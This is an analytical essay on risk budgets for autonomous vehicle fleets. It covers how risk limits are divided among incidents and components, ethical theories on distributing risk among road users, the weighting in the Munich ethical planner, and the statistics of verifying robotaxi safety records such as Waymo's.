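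Separate limits stop a planner from using the generous allowance for missing the scenery to fly through a no-fly zone. They also help with a problem that *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found in standard planners. The paper simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target without hitting anything on at least 60% of runs, using as little energy as possible. The standard planner met this requirement by keeping the robot near the start on some runs, which used almost no energy, and sending it on a long, safe route on the others. Similarly, an aircraft planner that minimises fuel could favour a permitted crash, because a crashed aircraft burns no more fuel.

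Schmid and colleagues solve this by counting energy use only in successful runs, so that low-energy failures don't improve a plan's score. On four obstacle courses, this reduced the energy used in successful runs by 1% to 24%. The robot now failed mainly when it took risks close to obstacles.

That improves deliveries but may not improve safety, because under the 60% requirement never leaving and hitting something count as the same kind of failure. People near the robot would much rather it stayed at the start. With separate limits for late deliveries and collisions, as in p-Sulu, the operator could allow many late deliveries but very few collisions.

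### From incidents to components

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), by Fredrik Warg and colleagues, proposes a similar division for a whole fleet. A quantitative risk norm starts with a maximum yearly frequency for each level of harm, such as death or serious injury. Engineers then list types of incident that don't overlap and together cover everything that could cause harm. They give each type a permitted frequency and check that the resulting frequency of each level of harm stays within its limit. The car industry's usual method, by contrast, rates each hazardous situation separately and never adds up the ratings.

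In this invented example for the robotaxi fleet, 1% of pedestrian collisions below 20 km/h and 10% of faster ones are fatal, as are 0.5% of collisions with other vehicles.

| Type of incident | Permitted per year | Expected deaths | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian below 20 km/h | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Hitting a pedestrian at 20 km/h or more | 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 30 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
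| Total | 42 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Limit | | 0.50 | 4.0 |

The limits allow more than one division of the budget. The operator could permit three fast collisions with pedestrians and only ten with vehicles. Total expected deaths would still be 0.45, but expected pedestrian deaths would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. The operator should also hold back part of the budget, since engineers rarely manage to list everything that could go wrong.

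Engineers can then use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, to divide an incident's allowance among components. They add the probabilities when any one of several causes is enough, and multiply the probabilities when several things must fail together, provided that the failures are independent.

Suppose a car is allowed to fail to stop for a clearly visible pedestrian once in a million encounters. The team allots 0.6 failures per million to detection, 0.3 to planning and 0.1 to the brakes. Detection fails only if the camera and the laser scanner both miss the pedestrian. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the scanner misses one in 2,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss one in 2 million, or 0.5 per million, within the allotment. But if heavy fog blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, detection fails at least 100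 times per million, more than 160 times the allotment.

When failures are related, adding their probabilities therefore overestimates the risk, while multiplying them underestimates it. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous, and the error is hard to find by testing each sensor separately. The team has to test the sensors together in conditions that could affect both, such as fog, low sun or a power fault.

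### Leftover and overspent budgets

Dividing a risk budget in a way that leaves part of it unused can make a system needlessly slow. On 100 simulated routes around an obstacle, Ono, Williams and Blackmore found that splitting a 1% limit equally produced a failure rate of only 0.02%, so 98% of the budget went unused. Optimising the division raised the failure rate to about 0.95% and reduced the driving cost by 7% to 8%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a failure does. The saving may be worthwhile if a failure means a scratched robot, but if it means an injured pedestrian, the unused budget benefits the people at risk.

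A running account can also make a car's behaviour depend on earlier events unrelated to the road ahead. Suppose two robotaxis reach the last crosswalk of their trips. One has 0.9 serious injuries per million trips left in its account and passes at 30 km/h. The other has 0.3 left after a difficult merge earlier in its trip and passes at 20 km/h. A pedestrian hidden by the van faces four times as much risk from the first car, only because its trip had been easier. An operator can look for this by checking whether recorded speeds at the same crosswalk vary with the remaining balance.

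The same thing can happen over a year. If the fleet used up its 0.5 expected deaths by the end of September and the budget were strictly enforced, every car would have to stay off the road until January. This could happen even if nobody had been hurt, because the deductions are based on estimated risk.

Giving risk a constant weight avoids most of this. At any weight between 1,111 and 11,111 hours per injury, both robotaxis pass the van at 20 km/h, however much of their budgets remains. The operator can set the weight so that the fleet should stay within its yearly budget, and use the account to check this. If the fleet uses 0.15 expected deaths in the first three months, it is on course for 0.6 by December. The operator can then raise the weight slightly for every car in April, which is better than stopping the fleet in the autumn.

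## Deciding who bears the risk and who chooses

A running total of expected deaths doesn't show which groups bear the risk, so an operator can stay within its budget while moving danger from one group to another. Suppose the operator must choose between two designs for its 3,067 robotaxis, before adding any further safety measures. The split of deaths between groups in this example is invented.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
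|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Both designs meet the limit of 2.8 deaths based on sober human driving. Design A halves the total, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise by more than 40%. Design B makes both vehicle occupants and people outside vehicles safer than they are with human drivers, but it results in 0.2 more deaths a year than design A. An operator that prefers B accepts 0.6 more deaths in vehicles to avoid 0.4 outside them, so it treats the death of a pedestrian or cyclist as at least 1.5 times as bad as the death of an occupant.

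A small change in steering can cause such a transfer. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler et al., 2021) describes a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. If the car moves away from the truck, its passengers are safer and the cyclist is in more danger. A 2014 Google patent described how a car might position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. The European Union has already banned bull bars, which shift risk in this way by protecting a vehicle's front but injuring pedestrians. A regulator can see a bull bar, but would have to analyse a great many drives to notice that a car keeps 20 centimetres closer to cyclists than to trucks.

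### Adding up risks across people

Standard risk analysis accepts a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh the total harm, so it would favour design A. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this rule lets a large enough gain for one person justify any loss to another. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak. The factory can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman because sending him would be unfair to him.

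A defender of adding up can reply that the ten neighbours are individuals too, and each would lose as much as the repairman. That is a good reply when the totals are so far apart. It is less convincing in a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), where the choice is between a 90% risk of death for one person and a 1% risk for each of a hundred. Many people would spread the risk, even though this raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 1.

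Hansson starts from a right not to have other people put you at risk, and asks when that right can be overridden. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, nobody could drive, because a stranger's trip does nothing for you. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may drive past me if I may drive past you, and the factory that makes your medicine may be near my home if the one that makes mine is near yours. But an exchange could leave everyone slightly better off while one class did all the dangerous work. Hansson's final condition is that each risk must belong to "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

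Under design A, people who both walk and ride in cars may well be safer overall, but a child who walks to school and never rides in a car is in more danger than before. Design B makes even this child safer, so it fits Hansson's condition better.

The condition is harder to defend if design B doesn't exist. Read strictly, it would let the child veto design A, and human drivers would go on causing 4.0 deaths a year. Compared with design A, that would mean 0.3 fewer deaths a year among pedestrians and cyclists but 2.3 more among people in vehicles. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it doesn't specify how much unfairness would be worth accepting to save two lives a year. A city might reasonably allow design A for a limited time and make the company pay for safer crossings.

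*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a more practical test, which sorts people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. A robotaxi passenger both bears the risk and benefits from it. The child only bears the risk, while the company's managers benefit and decide, and may never walk along the streets where the cars drive.

### Whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone

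Hansson assumes that putting someone at risk needs a justification even if nothing happens. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman, 2006) discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that makes this less obvious. Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. If the outcome decides who has a complaint, then when a car passes the parked van a million times at 40 km/h, only the two people it seriously injures have one.

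This is little help to engineers, who have to choose the speed before anyone knows who those two people will be. According to a review on Jotwell, the philosopher John Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have beforehand, rather than by the actual facts, as Thomson does. His standard includes a duty to investigate, so a company that never looked for crosswalks hidden by vans couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse.

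Oberdiek and others hold that a risk can itself be a harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* argues that three recent arguments for this view fail. Even so, someone can wrong another person without harming them, for example by secretly reading their diary.

The reason for imposing a risk matters as well as its size, which counts against another proposal, that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, say 1 in 500,000. Suppose somebody has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, with a single bullet in one of them, picks one at random, aims it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance that it fires is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet this surely wrongs the stranger. A car that passes the van at 20 km/h also imposes a small risk, a 1 in 5 million chance of seriously injuring someone, but it takes people where they need to go.

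Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They disagree about whether to measure people's complaints by the risk they faced beforehand or by the harm that resulted.

If complaints are judged before anyone is harmed, each person's complaint shrinks with their probability of harm. If design A's 1.0 deaths a year among pedestrians and cyclists were spread evenly over four million residents, each would face an annual risk of 1 in 4 million, which they might accept in return for cheap rides. One objection is that a city could impose the same risk by killing one resident a year, chosen by lottery. Contractualists can forbid deliberate killing separately, but whether they find the fleet's risk acceptable still depends on what they know about who bears it. If half the danger fell on 40,000 people who walk along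 the fleet's busiest streets, each would face an annual risk of 1 in 80,000, fifty times the average.

If complaints are judged after the event, the complaint of whoever dies counts in full, and no single passenger's saved minutes can outweigh it. This approach protects the unlucky but seems to rule out almost all driving, since somebody will eventually die. Defenders can reply that a ban on driving would also kill people, such as patients who reached hospital too late, and that their complaints count in full as well, though this reply works better for ambulances than for robotaxis.

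### Turning fairness into a formula

In 2023 Geisslinger and colleagues published the Munich planner described earlier, which tries to distribute risk fairly. For each possible path, it multiplies every road user's probability of collision by the estimated harm, H, to get that person's risk, R. The harm depends mainly on how much a crash would change the person's speed:

Δv(A) = m(B)/(m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α)

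Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root is the relative speed of the two parties, and the fraction makes the change larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. If the car hits a stationary 13,500 kg truck instead, the car's speed changes by 27 km/h.

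A second formula converts this change into a probability of serious injury:

H = 1/(1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c(area)))

The constants come from US crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The term c(area) depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Crashes on the driver's side looked worse in the records because that seat is more often occupied, so Geisslinger treated the two sides alike. The model also leaves out age, in line with German ethical guidelines, although the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a younger person.

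The planner then calculates four costs for the n road users involved:

- Lowest total risk: J(B) = ΣR(i)/n
- Equality: J(E) = the average of |R(i) − R(j)| over all pairs
- Worst-off: J(M) = (the largest H)^γ
- Responsibility: J(R) = Σ r(i)·R(i), with each r at least 0 and below 1

They combine as follows, where each w is a weight:

J(risk) = w(B)·J(B) + w(E)·J(E) + w(M)·J(M) − (w(B)/n)·J(R)

The minus sign makes the planner give less weight to the risk to anyone responsible for the danger. It assigns responsibility by mapping the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a cyclist would have to run a red light to be in a collision, the planner counts the cyclist as responsible. The lower weight could discourage people from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. But as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless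 or fleeing for their life, and the planner can't distinguish the two.

Small details of the formula have large ethical effects. The version in their 2022 preprint doesn't divide the responsibility term by n. With five road users, the planner could then lower its cost by endangering anyone whose r was above 0.2. Geisslinger's thesis identifies the danger of negative costs and divides the term by n, which stops the planner from lowering its cost this way.

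The equality term can also favour raising one person's risk when this helps nobody, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount x adds x/n to the average risk but takes 2x/n off the average difference. If the worst possible harm stays the same, the planner scores this change as an improvement whenever w(E) is more than half of w(B). The equal weights in the preprint's simulations meet this condition, but the weights in the thesis do not.

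### Three odd choices and 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger combined several principles because each can lead to an odd choice when used alone. The thesis gives three examples, each with two people and harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Principle | Option it chooses | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, none for the other | A 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each |
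| Equality | Certain harm of 1.0 for both | A 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one, none for the other |
| Worst-off | Certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each |

The second choice is absurd, but the third isn't, since many people would accept a guaranteed moderate injury to avoid a 50% chance of the worst one. The 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues has a better example. One option exposes a single person to a 1% chance of harm 1.0 and leaves everyone else unharmed, while the other causes everyone a harm of 0.99 for sure. The worst-off principle requires the second option, however many people it injures.

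For the thesis, Geisslinger ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with each principle alone, the principles combined, a selfish planner that counted only its own car's risk, and a planner that ignored risk. The table shows the total harm from all crashes. The column for other vehicles is the thesis's total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
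|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combination | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Risk ignored | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combination cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Harm rose by 0.51 in the automated car and by 1.07 in other vehicles, so people who had not chosen to ride in an automated car bore about two-thirds of the increase. Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car, but the car accounts for only about a third of the increase.

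Minimising total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the combination, and produced the least harm overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting other people's risk at all. Equality protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but raised total harm by more than a third. The worst-off principle did badly even for pedestrians and cyclists, probably because it doesn't account for how likely each harm is.

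These rankings are tentative. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the other road users followed fixed paths, so they never braked to avoid the car. There were so few crashes that a handful of different outcomes could reverse the small gap between the combined and selfish totals. Geisslinger also had to leave out the responsibility term, because road users can't be responsible for avoiding a crash if they are unable to react.

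### Who set the weights

The preprint left the choice of weights to "a social consensus". For the thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions. Each asked people to choose between two distributions of risk without knowing which person they would be. Geisslinger excluded participants who clicked through too quickly and averaged the answers of the remaining 247. This gave a weight of 53.5% to the lowest total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality.

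Geisslinger recruited the participants mainly through LinkedIn and a journal article. About 80% were men, and most were German and in their twenties. A more representative sample would fix that skew, but not the wide disagreement among participants. They were divided, for example, on whether to minimize total risk or protect the worst-off. Geisslinger concedes that an average of such views is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests that future studies ask people which settings they could accept.

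The researchers also chose which principles people could weigh. For 80.6% of participants, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected from random answers. That suggests the principles describe many people's choices in this survey, but the survey didn't let participants give pedestrians extra protection on the grounds that pedestrians had not agreed to the risk.

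### Who should have the authority

Himmelreich argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) that neither moral theories nor surveys can fully answer such questions, because these questions concern decisions that people make together. The argument draws on three concerns of political philosophy: reasonable people disagree, they want control over their own lives, and whoever decides for them needs legitimate authority. Even if a perfect survey found that 60% of residents preferred design A, the company would still have to explain why the pedestrians it endangers should accept the result.

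Manufacturers know most about what their cars can do, but their customers are passengers, not pedestrians. In a 2016 study that Geisslinger and colleagues cite, most participants thought that cars should minimise total harm but preferred to ride in one that protected them. A company that adopted design B could therefore lose customers to a competitor with a design that favours passengers more.

Owners could choose how their car distributes risk. In 2017, Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that would let users set their car anywhere between altruist and egoist, with higher insurance premiums for selfish settings. This respects the owner's freedom, and an elderly couple might choose to take more risk than a parent with young children. However, a higher premium doesn't make a selfish car safer for the cyclist beside it. Gogoll and Müller used game theory that same year to argue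 that one mandatory setting would be better for everyone. A compromise would let owners choose only settings that put more of the risk on themselves. However, robotaxi passengers don't own the car and may be sharing it with a child.

Regulators can impose the same rule on every company, so that none loses customers by protecting pedestrians. They also answer, at least indirectly, to those pedestrians. But they depend on companies for much of their information, and children and visitors can't vote. It is probably best for a public authority to consult each group of road users and set a risk limit for each, and for companies to choose designs within those limits. Under a rule that no group may be worse off than with human drivers, the company would have to reject design A, but it could still look for something better than B.

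### What consent can do

Consent can help justify the risk to passengers, but it doesn't remove the need for an authority. In the thesis, the combined planner's average estimated risk to its own car was about 50% higher than the selfish planner's. A company that chooses the combined planner should tell passengers this before they get in.

An autonomous car can't get everyone it passes to agree to the risk it poses to them. Hansson points out that if each person had to consent to every risk, everyone could block everyone else, and nobody could drive or heat a house with coal. The car's planner also chooses a new path ten times a second, so Geisslinger suggests that people might consent to its principles instead of to each decision.

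Some philosophers use hypothetical consent, asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagreed partly about whether people would know their chances of ending up in each position. Rawls's answer corresponds to the planner's worst-off term and Harsanyi's to its lowest-total term, so hypothetical consent doesn't settle how to weight the two terms.

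### What to publish

If people can't consent in advance, they at least need a way to object. The safety researchers Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander have proposed an ethics assurance case, modelled on the safety cases manufacturers already prepare. A developer would set out its ethical decisions in a structured argument with supporting evidence, so that others could examine them. This can't make a bad decision fair, and a company could write a persuasive case for design A, but critics could see which premises to challenge.

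Geisslinger discusses requiring companies to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements. Publishing the code would reveal the most, but it could give away trade secrets and would explain little if a neural network makes the decisions. The alternative is to test cars in chosen scenarios without looking inside the software. In some of the 2,000 simulations, the paths preferred under different principles were on average more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. Those scenarios would suit such tests, but regulators would still have to decide which path was right.

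A short table can give the public much of what it needs. It should list expected deaths and serious injuries for each group of road users, compare them with human driving, and show separate figures for the streets and people facing the most risk. The company should also publish its weights, the designs it rejected, who made the decision and how to challenge it. With these figures for designs A and B, a pedestrians' association could show that B would have left its members safer than before, despite causing 0.2 more deaths a year overall than A, and ask why the company chose A.

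## Checking that the system keeps to its budget

Expected deaths are estimates, so the operator has to check them against what its cars do. The fleet in the running example has a budget of 0.5 deaths a year over 336 million miles, or one death per 672 million miles, so the operator has to measure something that should happen very rarely.

### The rule of three

Suppose the fleet drives n miles without a death. If the chance of a death in each mile is p, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

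(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no events, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an event is about 3/n. A trial can be a mile, an hour or one pass of the parked van. A fleet therefore has to drive about 300 million miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that it causes less than one death per 100 million miles.

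| Limit | Driving needed with no event | Time for 3,067 cars |
|---|---|---|
| One death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 11 months |
| The EU's indicative one death per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 2.7 years |
| The operator's one death per 672 million miles | 2.0 billion miles | 6 years |
| Aviation's one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 268 years |

A fleet can meet its limit and still fail this test. If its true rate is exactly at the limit, it has only a 5% chance of driving the required distance without a death. If its true rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. If one death occurs, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7, so the operator needs 3.2 billion miles instead of 2.0 billion.

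In 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out what such tests would take. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse, which would have taken 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that a fleet is better by a given amount is harder still. The distance needed is:

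n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would take roughly 500 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

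### What the robotaxi record shows

Fleets have since grown enough to answer some of these questions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five urban areas, and it publishes this comparison with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
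| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figures come from police records in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

The 95% reduction in the last row is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report. Two late additions would lower the reduction to 91%.

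The figures for single cities need more careful reading. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 67 million miles without a serious crash, which by the rule of three implies a reduction of at least 70%. In Atlanta, they drove only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two serious crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none over that distance about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta figure is weak evidence that the cars are safer.

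Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made their own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%). In seven of the 64 crashes, nobody recorded how badly, if at all, people were hurt. If all seven caused injuries, the injury-crash reduction falls to about 72%.

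Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues consider this a statistical bias, though having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit. They found no clear difference for cyclists, because three crashes were too few to show one. Waymo now has five times the mileage and reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 for human drivers.

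Other critics object that the benchmark includes distracted drivers and old cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The old cars raise the problem of a risk subsidy, described earlier, but insurance data show that newer equipment explains little of the gap. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. Nobody has a good figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

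Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison of deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of them apparently Waymo's fault. The latest was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The 271.3 million miles do not cover that crash, so they include at most two of the three.

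Teoh and colleagues' data give a rough benchmark. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on similar roads, which is equivalent to about six in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with a long-run average of six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but it just misses the usual 5% standard, and the two sets of figures weight the cities differently. The record is much too short to check a budget as strict as one death per 672 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would only show a rate below one per 90 million.

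### Indirect evidence

Deaths are too rare to count, so engineers look for evidence that accumulates faster, most obviously injuries. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's first test takes 3.9 million miles, compared with 275 million for deaths.

A team that estimates deaths from injuries has to assume a ratio between them, though, and automation can change that ratio. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, so at the human ratio it would have had about ten serious crashes, but it had about three. Here the human ratio overestimated serious crashes. It would underestimate them for a car that avoided almost every minor collision but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

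Simulation lets a team study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the reconstructed crashes all involved human drivers, the exercise can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, for example by stopping without warning in fast traffic.

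A safety case combines such evidence with an analysis of the design, which changes how much evidence is needed from road miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. No company would build one without taking many precautions first, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence.

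Suppose a new car causes one death per billion miles if its design works as intended, and one per 100 million if it has a flaw that the engineers missed. A team that is 90% sure of its design can be 96% sure after 100 million miles without a death. A team that starts at 50% reaches only 71% after the same distance, and needs about 340 million miles to reach 96%. A good safety case can therefore replace a lot of driving. But an overconfident team that starts at 90% will reach 96% just as fast as a careful one, so somebody outside the company should check the evidence for the starting figure.

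Software updates weaken all of this evidence. Waymo pools its miles across many versions of its software, because dividing them by version would leave too few for each. If our operator released a new version every two months, its fleet would drive 56 million miles on each, enough to show a death rate below one per 19 million miles. To rely on miles from earlier versions, the operator has to argue that the update didn't make anything worse.

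### Why an optimiser strains its own estimates

The estimates that go into a risk budget usually come from the same process that chooses the design, which makes them too low. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to err in its favor, so the top option's estimate tends to be too favorable.

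Suppose engineers compare ten designs for driving past the van, all of which would really cause 1.0 serious injury per million passes. The engineers don't know this. Their simulation gives each design an estimate with a random error, whose standard deviation is 0.3. A typical set of results, in order, is:

0.54, 0.70, 0.80, 0.89, 0.96, 1.04, 1.11, 1.20, 1.30, 1.46

The average is 1.0, so the simulation isn't biased. But an optimiser that minimises risk picks the first design, and the safety documents give its risk as 0.54, a little over half the true figure. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations below the truth. The gap is 0.85 for three estimates and about 3.2 for a thousand.

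A cap doesn't prevent this. With a cap of 0.5 injuries, each of these designs has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 39%. If one does, the optimiser will find it.

The example is a bad case because the designs are equally risky and their errors are independent. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulations, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. A driving planner may compare hundreds of paths, but neighbouring paths share most of their errors, so the expected disappointment is smaller than the number of paths suggests.

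The simplest remedy is to run the chosen design through a fresh set of simulations and use only the new result. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average of all the options:

adjusted risk = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the designs. If k is 0.5, the estimate of 0.54 becomes 0.77. In the example, none of the variance comes from real differences, so k is 0 and the adjusted estimate is 1.0, which is correct.

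Fresh simulations don't help if the simulator is wrong. The car with a sideways position error of 30 centimetres kept 99 centimetres from the van to limit the risk at each step to 0.05%. If rain triples the error on 1% of drives, the true risk is about 0.19% per step, nearly four times the limit, and almost three-quarters of it comes from those drives. An optimiser makes such mistakes worse because it tends to select whatever the model wrongly rates as safe. For example, if the model underestimates the danger of wet streets, the planner will send more cars down them.

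New conditions cause similar errors. Waymo notes that its five areas get no appreciable snow, so its record contains no evidence about driving in snow.

People also adapt to the system. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop and twice as many step out from behind the van, a car passing at 20 km/h will cause 0.4 injuries per million passes instead of 0.2. Passengers may also travel more. If robotaxis replace human driving, they would have to cover more than five times the miles they replace before injury crashes rose, but if their passengers would otherwise have taken the train, every extra mile adds some risk. So Waymo's figures don't support its argument that its service could raise total crashes only if it increased all driving by more than 80%.

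### Numbers that nobody can verify

A critic may say that a budget of 0.5 deaths a year is false precision, because it is a guess that nobody can verify before launch. Designs A and B from the previous section would cause 2.0 and 2.2 deaths a year. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the fleet would have to drive for about 300 years before anyone could tell those rates apart, so a company that chose A for its lower total would be relying entirely on its model.

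Published figures can also distract from problems they don't measure. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams.

People can at least prove a numerical budget wrong. No count of deaths contradicts a promise of "reasonable" safety, but if an operator promises 0.5 deaths a year and three people die in the first year, anyone can calculate that the chance of three or more deaths was 1.4% if the promise was true. Confirming the budget takes six years without a death, but a few months with several deaths could refute it. Critics can also question the assumptions behind a number before anyone dies, such as the ratio of injuries to deaths. Kalra and Paddock wanted regulation to work this way, with rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

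The reply is stronger, as long as the operator publishes the uncertainty along with the number and doesn't use it for decisions that the number is too uncertain to support. If the estimates for A and B could each be wrong by half, a difference of 0.2 deaths is no reason to prefer A, and the company should decide on other grounds, such as who bears the risk.

### Signs of a missed budget

Deaths are too rare to show an operator quickly whether its fleet is within budget. If the true rate doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 deaths a year, there would still be a 78% chance of no deaths in the next three months. The incident types from the fleet's risk norm are more useful. The operator allowed 30 collisions with other vehicles a year, or 7.5 a quarter, so it could set an alarm at 13 collisions in a quarter. A fleet within its budget would set this off by chance in about 4% of quarters, or about once in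 six years, while a fleet with twice the permitted rate would set it off in 73% of quarters.

The operator can also compare its predictions with what actually happens. If its planners' risk estimates add up to 20 collisions in a quarter and the fleet has 35, the estimates are too low, and so are the deductions from the risk budget.

Such comparisons need consistent records. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But Teoh and colleagues note that US regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025, so some of the fall may come from the new rule. They also had to merge 1,692 overlapping reports into 977 incidents, and could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the law doesn't require companies to publish their mileage. They recommend that regulators require companies to report mileage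 every month, by location.

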